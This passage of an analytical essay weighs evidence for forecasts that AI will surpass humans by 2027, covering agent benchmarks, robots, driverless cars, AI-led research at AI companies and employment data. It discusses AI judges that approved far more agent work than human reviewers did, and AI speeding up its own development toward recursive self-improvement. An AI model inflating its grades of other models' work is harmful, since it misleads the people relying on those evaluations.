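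The automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. In log-odds, that is a rise from −3.66 to −1.67, or about 0.25 a month. If that pace continued, agents would reach 50% (log-odds of zero) in about seven more months and 90% (log-odds of 2.20) in about 16 months, in November 2027. That would closely match the forecasts for the end of 2027.

But two points can't support such a precise prediction. The starting point rests on six successes, and luck could easily have made it three or ten. With three, agents would reach 90% in about 11 months, and with ten, in about 21. The table shows how other reasonable choices change the dates, counting from July 2026:

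| Assumption | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% continues | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Fable 5 would have scored 10% in the old setup (invented), and only that part of the rise continues | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| The trend ends at Opus 4.8's 8.3%, leaving out Fable 5 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| From 15.8%, scores rise at GDPval's earlier pace | September 2027 | April 2029 |

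The last row uses a score of 13.7% for GPT-4o, from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Scores took about 15 months to rise from there to Opus 4.1's 47.6%, a gain of only 0.12 a month in log-odds. On Agents' Last Exam, scores rose from 24.0% to 38.2% between the summer and autumn of 2026, a gain of 0.67 in log-odds at a pace between the other two.

All four rows also assume that the same kind of progress will enable agents to complete the remaining projects. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as work that professionals can do quickly but agents still can't do. If a fifth of the projects needed skills that were hardly improving, the automation rate would level off near 80% even if agents could complete all the others.

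Testing one new model would help a lot to show whether the fast trend is continuing. If it is, the best agent of November 2026 should score about 34%, while at GDPval's pace it should score about 23%. With 240 projects, a score could be off by about six points either way by chance, so a result near either figure would favour that pace over the other. In late July, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed nothing newer than Fable 5.

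### An AI judge that was too generous

New models would get scores sooner if people didn't have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the agent's and the freelancer's files in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it accepted about the same share of four older models' work as people had, roughly 3%. Then they tried it on newer models:

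| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

For GPT-5.5, these figures mean that people accepted 15 projects and the judge accepted 43. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted, so most of its approvals were wrong.

In one project, for example, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made by an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it properly to catch this. The Center argues that AI judges share the weaknesses of the agents they grade, because judging the work also requires skilled use of professional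 software.

The calibration probably contributed to the error too. It matched the overall share of accepted work, which doesn't show that the judge accepted the right projects. If the judge partly rewarded a professional appearance, it would have passed few of the older models' projects but many of the newer models' failures, because they looked better.

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly (the rank correlation with people's scores was 0.90), so it is useful for telling which of two agents is better. But forecasts of when agents will match professionals depend on the actual success rate, and the judge's error on GPT-5.5, measured in log-odds, equals nearly five months of progress at the fast trend's pace.

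GDPval also introduced an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. That agreement may not hold for newer models, since the Remote Labor Index judge also looked accurate on the models used to calibrate it. An AI judge therefore needs to be checked against a fresh sample of human verdicts for each new generation of models.

### Long projects were no harder

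On METR's software tasks, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, the success rates of the three newest models stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

With so few successes, the success rate could look flat across project lengths even if it declined gently, but probably not if it declined as steeply as METR found. Suppose a model succeeds at 35% of three-hour projects. With METR's average slope of 0.6, it would succeed at about 5% of 48-hour projects, a drop that would probably be visible even in this small sample. With the much shallower slope that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks, the rate would fall only to about 28%, which could easily go undetected.

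The Center argues that agents' success depends more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some short jobs. An architect may need a day to draw 40 similar windows, which is easy to automate, but only 20 minutes to notice that the entrance feels unwelcoming, which is harder to automate.

This weakens forecasts that assume agents will be able to do a month-long project once their time horizon reaches a month. Agents might also complete such projects sooner. For freelance work, tracking success separately for each kind of project is better, because the average can rise quickly while performance on animation or music transcription barely improves.

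### Clients who change their minds

All three benchmarks fix the request before the agent starts. In practice, a client may ask an architect for three bedrooms, then see the first sketch and realise that he wants two and a study. The architect then has to work out what else must change and whether the client can still afford it. A benchmark that starts from the final brief does not test this part of the job.

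Leaving out client feedback can also make the test harder for agents. A client who dislikes the colour of a logo normally asks for another colour, but on the Remote Labor Index the agent's work fails. The freelancer's version may already include changes that the client requested. Fable 5 failed 84% of projects and might have completed some of them after one round of comments, though an agent that needed ten rounds would soon lose clients.

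The benchmark's projects also don't involve colleagues. In practice, a structural engineer may tell the architect that a wall can't move, and a planning officer may want a lower roof. Mazeika et al. acknowledge that an agent could score 100% on their benchmark and still do worse than people at work that requires a team or contact with the client.

### Learning on the job

Professionals should do better work for a client with each project, as they learn what the client likes and where the client's old drawings are wrong. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests some of this kind of learning with 120 series of five related assignments, covering 89 professional roles. An agent must pass each assignment before it can attempt the next.

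In one series of assignments, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent first lists which newer bug fixes affect the company's chip. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a customer notice about known faults. Later assignments reuse earlier results, so an agent that has kept good notes should have an advantage. The model itself doesn't change during the test, so the agent can learn only through the notes, files and procedures that its harness stores.

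The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each. When it could revise once after feedback on the kind of mistake it had made, it passed 47.7% and finished 23.3% of the series.

These scores understate how well the agent did on the assignments it attempted, because any assignment it never reached counts as failed. Its published pass rates imply that, with revisions, it passed about 76% of the assignments it attempted. At that rate, it would pass five in a row about 25% of the time (0.76⁵), close to the 23.3% of series it finished. Its results therefore mostly reflect ordinary failures adding up, with no clear sign that it did worse as a series went on. But the series in which it got far may have been easier, which could hide a decline.

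The results also don't show that the agent learned. To test that, the researchers say they would need a matched run in which the agent starts each series without the knowledge it saved from earlier ones. If it did much worse in that run, this would show that its stored experience helped. The harness clearly matters, since six models' pass rates averaged 11.4 percentage points higher in one harness than in another. Either better memory or better tools could explain that difference.

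An AI judge marks this test too, and it agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. An assignment has about 27 criteria, and the agent must satisfy them all. If the judge's errors were independent and equally common on good work, the judge would pass a perfect submission only about 42% of the time. The actual effect must be smaller, because Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments on its first attempt. But a low error rate on individual criteria can still produce a high one on whole assignments, so the researchers should report how often the judge agrees with people about whole assignments.

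A better test of whether AI surpasses humans would follow the same clients for months. Researchers could, for example, recruit 300 clients in ten occupations and randomly assign each either an agent or a competent professional for six successive jobs. Everyone would communicate by text, and the agent's replies would be delayed so that its speed didn't give it away. Clients could change their minds, complain and refer to earlier jobs. The researchers would record how much work clients accepted, how long they spent explaining what they wanted, the total cost, and any serious faults discovered later.

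Matching the professionals in most of the ten occupations, including design work with no answer key, would be very strong evidence for the moderate version of the claim. The time clients spent explaining would also show whether the agents were learning. If that time fell steadily for the professionals but not for the agents, the agents might be good replacements for freelancers hired once, but poor ones for an architect who has worked with the same client for ten years.

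## What would robots and driverless cars have to show?

Musk's forecast about "anything digital" leaves out physical work such as building a house, while "almost everything" and "all fields", read literally, include it. Robots' failures at such work would refute a forecast about all fields, but they are hardly evidence against the digital forecast, which could come true even if no robot ever laid a brick.

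Amodei's written definition falls in between. His "powerful AI" has no body, but it can control existing robots through a computer. AI could meet this definition without better robots, but it would have to operate today's robots well, presumably at least as well as a person with a remote control.

### Why physical skills are hard to learn

Language models learn from billions of pages that people had already written, but there is no similar record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, calls data the biggest constraint on robots, because every example requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a yearly contest in which software controls a simulated household robot, gives entrants 20,000 demonstrations by human operators, totalling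 1,950 hours, or about one person's working year. The software receives images, distances and the positions of the robot's joints, but no touch or force readings.

Robots also take longer to practice than language models do. The small language models that Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics made about 61,000 attempts each in three hours. A BEHAVIOR task takes a human operator nearly six minutes on average, so at that pace one real robot would need about eight months, running day and night, to make as many attempts. Someone would also have to put the kitchen back in order after each attempt. Simulators avoid both problems, but skills for handling objects carry over from simulation to reality less reliably than skills for moving around.

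Mistakes can also be expensive. A robot that folds 95% of shirts well is useful because its owner can refold the rest, but a robot that loads 20 glasses a day into a dishwasher and drops 1% of them breaks one about every five days.

Long tasks also require a robot's software to keep track of its progress, because the robot sees almost the same picture when lifting a radio as when putting it back. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) describe this problem in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, which covers their winning entry in the first BEHAVIOR Challenge. They trained the software only on successful attempts, so it had no examples of what to do after dropping something.

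### What a video of a robot can prove

Rivière and Denain (2026) write in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, that most robot demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. In one company's film, a robot waters plants but doesn't appear to be working on its own. In another, a robot turns a key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that lock. A third robot positions the planks of a shelf while a person puts in all the screws.

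If a company films 50 attempts and publishes the best, a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and one that succeeds 95% of the time is practically certain to have one. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.1, so the film is almost no evidence of which robot it shows.

Selecting only the best results can greatly raise a robot's score. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up system in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed about 41% of tasks. The figure rose to 79.5% when the team kept only the best result for each test from all its past evaluations. The team calls this higher figure an optimistic upper bound.

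A remotely operated demonstration still shows what the robot's body can do. If a person can make the robot fold a sheet, its arms and grippers are good enough for the task, and only the software is missing. An uncut recording is better evidence about the software. The company Figure published an hour of a humanoid robot sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed, but Figure chose the packages, the place and which hour to publish.

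### Where the 12% figure comes from

"Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks," according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the online summary of its robotics and benchmark results. That figure is the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner's 12.4% success rate, which involved no real robot or home. The tasks are real only in that the benchmark's makers asked people which chores they would want a robot to do.

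The test was also easier than the summary suggests. The same 50 tasks appeared in training and in the final evaluation, and Larchenko and his co-authors say that the contest "requires very limited generalization". Because the tasks were the same, they replaced written instructions with a learned code for each task, so the software couldn't have understood a request for any other task.

The figure is out of date as well:

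| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes and other scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of the human average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tasks the winner fully completed | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's score with partial credit | 26.0% | 68.3% |

In their own tests, the runners-up completed 43.8% of the new tasks and 38.1% of the old ones, so the new tasks may have been slightly easier. But 38.1% is about three times the previous winner's rate, with less time allowed. The winning score rose by 1.9 log-odds in a year, and another rise of that size would take it to about 86% in autumn 2027. Two contests are too few to establish a trend, and success still varies greatly by task. One system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but never managed to clean a patio.

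Small changes can still make these systems fail. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the robot cooks bacon. In seven of the ten public tests, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the training demonstrations, a change a human cook would hardly notice. The team's score on this task fell from 0.757 the year before to zero. The shelf can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also scored zero in the other three tests.

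The same team compared its failures on ten tasks from both years. Errors in the order of steps fell by about half, while failures of dexterity, such as not picking something up properly, stayed at about 30. Some of the dexterity failures may have appeared only because the robot now gets far enough to attempt the difficult movements. Even so, the comparison suggests planning is improving faster than dexterity.

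### A language model at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot, which is close to what Amodei's definition requires. Astra looked at the camera images, measured positions and set goals, such as moving a gripper to a point. An ordinary control program then worked out how to move the joints. Nobody retrained Astra for the test, but it first practised on other versions of each task, compared its movements with human demonstrations and wrote notes for later use.

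On 14 tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 with partial credit, compared with 0.108 for the software trained on demonstrations. This gap exaggerates Astra's general advantage because the team chose tasks on which the trained software was weak and, in many cases, Astra had already done better. He and colleagues note that another team, SenseNova, tried Astra once on each of the 100 tasks, with prepared notes, and reported a 37% success rate. That is not far below the results of the best systems built for the contest, though with only 100 attempts, luck could shift the figure by about nine points either way.

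This is good evidence that general reasoning can carry over to physical tasks, but much weaker evidence that Astra could work in a kitchen. The simulation stopped whenever Astra was thinking, and an attempt typically took about 17 times as long as the simulated events, so real bacon would have burned. Each attempt also cost tens of dollars, and Astra had trouble with pouring and other fast movements.

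### Robots in real places

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence for real robots in February 2026, task by task. Most of it came from the companies that make them:

| Task | Best reported reliability | Speed | New places or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Many kinds of object, in a space arranged for the robot |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About five times slower | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
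| Folding harder items, such as jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower | Some evidence |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About five times slower | Not shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Only parts attempted | Up to 2.5 times slower for those parts | Not shown |

Robots do best where people can arrange the surroundings for them, as in the BMW factory where Figure's robot worked. Stanford HAI reports that over 11 months the robot worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. That is about 72 parts an hour. This shows impressive endurance at one repetitive job, but it doesn't show that the robot could have done a second job in the same factory.

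Slowness matters less than it might seem, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time if she is out. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be *transfer*, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the shirt-folding result, has the best evidence of transfer, including reports of its robots tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. But these are the company's claims about its own robots, and the robots often needed more than one try.

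RoboArena is one outside test of real robots. Evaluators in different places compare two systems at a time without knowing which is which. The ranking can show which systems are better, but not how close any of them comes to human performance.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide far more evidence than household robots because the public uses them. By late 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 2,500 driverless taxis in American cities and provided about 450,000 trips a week, according to Stanford HAI. Baidu's service in China provided roughly 11 million driverless rides that year, up from 1.5 million in 2022. Passengers choose the destinations and the traffic is unrehearsed, so these trips are much stronger evidence than any demonstration.

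Driverless cars are weaker evidence about other physical work. Driving mostly involves avoiding objects, but housework involves touching them, which requires more precision. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

Crash reports alone can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In the United States, reports of incidents involving automated driving rose from between about 10 and 25 a month in the early 2020s to often more than 80 a month in late 2024 and 2025, but the number of trips also grew greatly. A fair comparison looks at crashes per mile on the same kinds of road, and counts the same kinds of crash, because companies must report minor bumps that people often don't. Waymo's researchers have published comparisons of this kind that favour its cars. These results apply only to the places and weather in which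 the cars have driven, and Waymo's main cities, including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, get little snow. The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with, since a sober, attentive driver is harder to beat than the average one.

Deaths are too rare to compare quickly. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet just as dangerous as that would still have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so even a fleet with a perfect record would need to drive about that far to show convincingly that it was safer. If we assume an average trip of five miles, Waymo's taxis would take about two and a half years to drive that far at their late-2025 rate. Injuries are much more common, so comparing injury rates can support a conclusion far sooner.

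METR measured progress differently, using reports from Tesla owners of how far their cars drove before the person at the wheel took over. It converted distances into times, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If drivers take over every k minutes on average, at a constant rate, then

chance of driving t minutes without a takeover = e^(−t/k)

This probability is 50% when t is about 0.69k, and that value of t is the time horizon. METR estimated in 2025 that Tesla's horizon was growing by about 0.6 doublings a year, or roughly 50%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car needs help once every ten hours and could do without a driver if it needed help only once every 10,000 hours. Getting there would take ten doublings, which is about 17 years at Tesla's rate, or just over three years if the horizon doubled every four months, as it has for software.

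The estimate is rough, partly because owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the same calculation. The slow rate therefore applies to one company's system and doesn't limit how fast driverless cars in general, let alone robots, can improve.

### A trial in places nobody has prepared

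A convincing trial of a general-purpose robot would take place where its makers have never been. Suppose outsiders choose 50 homes and 50 small workplaces, and the people at each site name 20 jobs on the day, such as changing a bed or assembling a shelf. One robot system attempts all 2,000 jobs without new training. A competent person who is equally new to the site does the same jobs from the same instructions. The testers publish uncut video of every attempt and record every breakage, every injury and every time a remote operator helps.

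If the robot succeeded about as often as the person, worked at a similar speed and caused serious accidents no more often, that would be very strong evidence that AI had reached human level at ordinary physical work. Success at only one job, or in only one building, would be much weaker evidence, because practice could explain it. To show that AI surpasses skilled workers, the testers would also need to compare the robot with bricklayers, nurses and electricians at their own trades.

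The BEHAVIOR Challenge could provide a cheaper early sign by withholding 20 tasks until the final test and keeping the simulation running while the software computes its next action. If entrants still completed most of the tasks, the rise from 12.4% to 48.2% would be much stronger evidence. If the best robots in late 2027 still need training for each new chore, AI will not have surpassed humans in "all fields", even if it is very good at designing houses.

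## What should appear in research and the economy if the claim is right?

In all the tests so far, someone sets AI a task and marks the result. If AI is about to surpass people in most domains, its effects should also show up where nobody is testing it. AI companies should make faster progress, and old scientific problems should start getting solved. Output, wages and employment should change later.

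The early signs can appear once a few organisations change how they work. An AI company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. An architecture practice is slower to change because its contracts run for years, its insurer asks who checked the drawings, and its staff know the old software. Even if a model could do an architect's whole job tomorrow, employment among architects might hardly change for several years.

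Suppose a reader again gives a 20% chance to the moderate version of the claim, that by the end of 2027 agents could do complete jobs in most computer-based occupations as well as competent professionals. With invented numbers, the early and late signs would change her estimate like this:

| Observation | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
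|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research has sped up by the end of 2027 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% |
| AI research hasn't sped up by then | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| No large change in employment by the end of 2027 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 19% |
| No large change by the end of 2029 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 12% |
| No large change by the end of 2032 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 3% |

Normal employment in 2027 would be almost no evidence either way, because we would expect it whether or not the claim is right. If employment is still normal by 2032, that would be strong evidence that the agents of 2027 weren't as good as the claim requires.

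### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish measurements of how far AI has taken over their own research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

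Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. On freelance projects, an AI judge accepted up to 2.9 times as much work as people did. If Anthropic's ratings were inflated by the same factor, the true share of AI R&D work led by Claude would be about 9% rather than 26%, which would still be a large rise in six months.

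OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. In OpenAI's data for the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

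By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person. This ratio measures effort, since an hour an agent spends making no progress counts as much as an hour in which it finds a bug. Attendance at office hours may be better evidence. Several teams set up these sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, but fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. The sessions weren't meant to measure AI, so nobody had a reason to skew the attendance numbers.

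People still decide which ideas to pursue and which results to believe, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. An outside study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, suggests why. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

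Two projects are a very small sample, since agents that satisfied the authors 30% of the time would still fail both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The result still contrasts sharply with CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on that test rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Repeating research has become easy for AI much sooner than doing original research that experts accept.

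### Is AI research getting faster?

A company could automate much of its research and still progress no faster, so the pace of progress is better evidence than the amount of automation. Anthropic has set a threshold for taking extra safety measures. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

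The estimates have risen since. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's later figure of 1.9 times was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also concluded the August report had understated the acceleration. The earlier finding that the pace had not doubled is therefore out of date, but the new one is far from certain. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

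METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, slightly below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee's blog.

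Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report. In a randomised trial METR ran with experienced programmers in early 2025, those who could use AI took 19% longer but believed it had made them faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a good reason to prefer measured output to opinions.

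The benchmark evidence has weaknesses too. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to "messy" ones. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The estimated speed-up falls only to about 1.7 times without the newest unreleased models, whose scores outsiders can't check. But thezvi grants that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that publishing the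 causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

Higher spending could also explain faster AI progress. Even if training compute isn't growing faster, a company can spend more on experiments and agents. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Garicano and Imas that each unit of progress now costs more than the last. If they are right, progress could slow when spending stops growing.

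Naam is sceptical for a different reason in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and he found little improvement between January and July. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, an improvement of size 1 helps AI produce a second of size r, then a third of size r², and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1, and the loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1. If he is right, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help adds only 11% to 25% to the original improvement.

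Naam's article appeared before METR's findings, and his OpenAI data end in July, so it can't rule out a recent speed-up at Anthropic. But even if he is right about the loop, AI could surpass people in most domains without one. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make about 27 months' worth of progress in the 14 months from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2027. METR's wider estimate gives a range of 18 to 42 months' worth. Whether that is enough depends on how far AI still lags behind people in the parts of ordinary jobs where it is improving most slowly.

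### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that AI had produced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down, for example by giving an infinite speed.

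The result has not been formally validated, and Todd thinks validation could take several years (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

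Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a mathematician has to check that this is the intended statement. A small mistake in a definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. Someone also has to judge which results matter, because the number of manuscripts doesn't show this.

The whole collection is more robust evidence than any one proof. If a third of the 722 manuscripts turned out to be wrong (a hypothetical figure), about 480 would remain, and it would still be very hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he admits he was wrong about mathematics.

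Discoveries may come more slowly in subjects without proofs, so a model that seems brilliant in mathematics could contribute almost nothing to biology. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If a computer can check them all, the chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each idea needs a laboratory experiment and there is time for only 20, the chance falls to 2%. To get back above 60%, the model would need ideas with a 5% chance of being right, 50 times the original chance.

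Naam expects this kind of narrow superintelligence wherever a machine can easily check the answers. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out, an AI company can have a model write many mathematics problems and then train on the ones that pass an automatic check. This wouldn't work for designing a pleasant school, because a machine can't easily check whether a design succeeds.

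AI research falls between mathematics and biology. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion quotes, thinks it closely resembles mathematics because persistence and a wide search can find many easy improvements. That seems right for small experiments that a computer can score in an hour, but less convincing for ideas that work only in the largest models, because each test may need a long and expensive training run. So the mathematics results are fairly good evidence that AI will speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence about architecture, management or medicine.

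### Why much more code leads to only a few more programs

Outside the AI companies, programming should be one of the first fields where AI raises output, because programmers adopted it early and can check much of its work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). There was no corresponding rise in downloads.

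We would expect the gap between the first two figures if writing code is only one of several steps. Suppose a team spends 36 hours of each release writing code and 64 hours deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and answering users. AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, so it takes about 13 hours. The whole release then takes 77 hours instead of 100, and the team can produce 30% more releases a year. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56%.

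This is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from the design of computers. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The same formula shows how Anthropic's staff could be right about their own speed while METR is right about the company's. If a 12-fold speed-up applied to 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would go twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is already becoming the constraint at the company as Claude writes more of it.

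Progress can look slow until AI can also do the next step. Suppose 40 of the 64 remaining hours are review and testing, and AI makes that work 2.8 times as fast too. The release then takes 51 hours, and output is 96% above the original level instead of 30%. A modest effect on output today is therefore weak evidence that the effect will stay modest.

But bottlenecks are harder to reconcile with the claim than slow adoption is. AI may already be able to do the whole job even if firms are slow to use it. If programmers use AI every day and review and planning still hold back their output, then either AI can't do those steps well enough or the firm doesn't yet trust it to. Under the moderate version of the claim, an agent completes the job without expert help, so the human steps should largely disappear. The 30% figure is evidence that they had not disappeared when the data were collected.

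Some of the extra code may also have been worthless, since a tool that writes three lines where one would do raises activity without making the software do more. The flat downloads might mean that the new releases were less useful, or only that users have no more time than before to try new software. If the second explanation is right, even perfect programming agents would hardly increase downloads.

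### Adoption and jobs so far

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. That is a gain of 0.25 in log-odds. If the log-odds keep rising at that pace, half of all firms will use AI after about three and a half more years. A firm counts as a user even if AI only drafts its emails, so the share of work done with AI is much lower. Todd gives 5.7% as the share of work tasks in which people used AI at the end of 2025.

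In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Adoption delay could explain this, since a firm pays for software and training before it saves anything. Bottlenecks could also explain it, as could competition that forces firms to pass their savings on to customers.

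AI has had no large visible effect on total employment, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is compatible with the title of their update, which begins "No Widespread Displacement". If these young workers made up 2% of the workforce (an invented figure), a 19% shortfall would reduce total employment by only about 0.4%.

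A gap of 19% also doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. The gap would be the same size if employment grew by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in the exposed jobs. AI may have taken over the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners, but the gap could have other causes. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and may still be correcting for it. High interest rates hurt businesses that depend on future growth, which have many of the exposed jobs. Some managers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the gap reflects their forecasts rather than what AI can do.

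Better comparisons could distinguish between these explanations. If interest rates are the cause, young people should also struggle in rate-sensitive work that AI can't do, such as construction, and the gap should narrow when rates fall. If AI is doing beginners' work, firms that use it heavily should hire fewer beginners than similar firms that don't, while producing just as much. A firm that cut hiring only because it expected AI to improve would probably produce less or overwork its staff.

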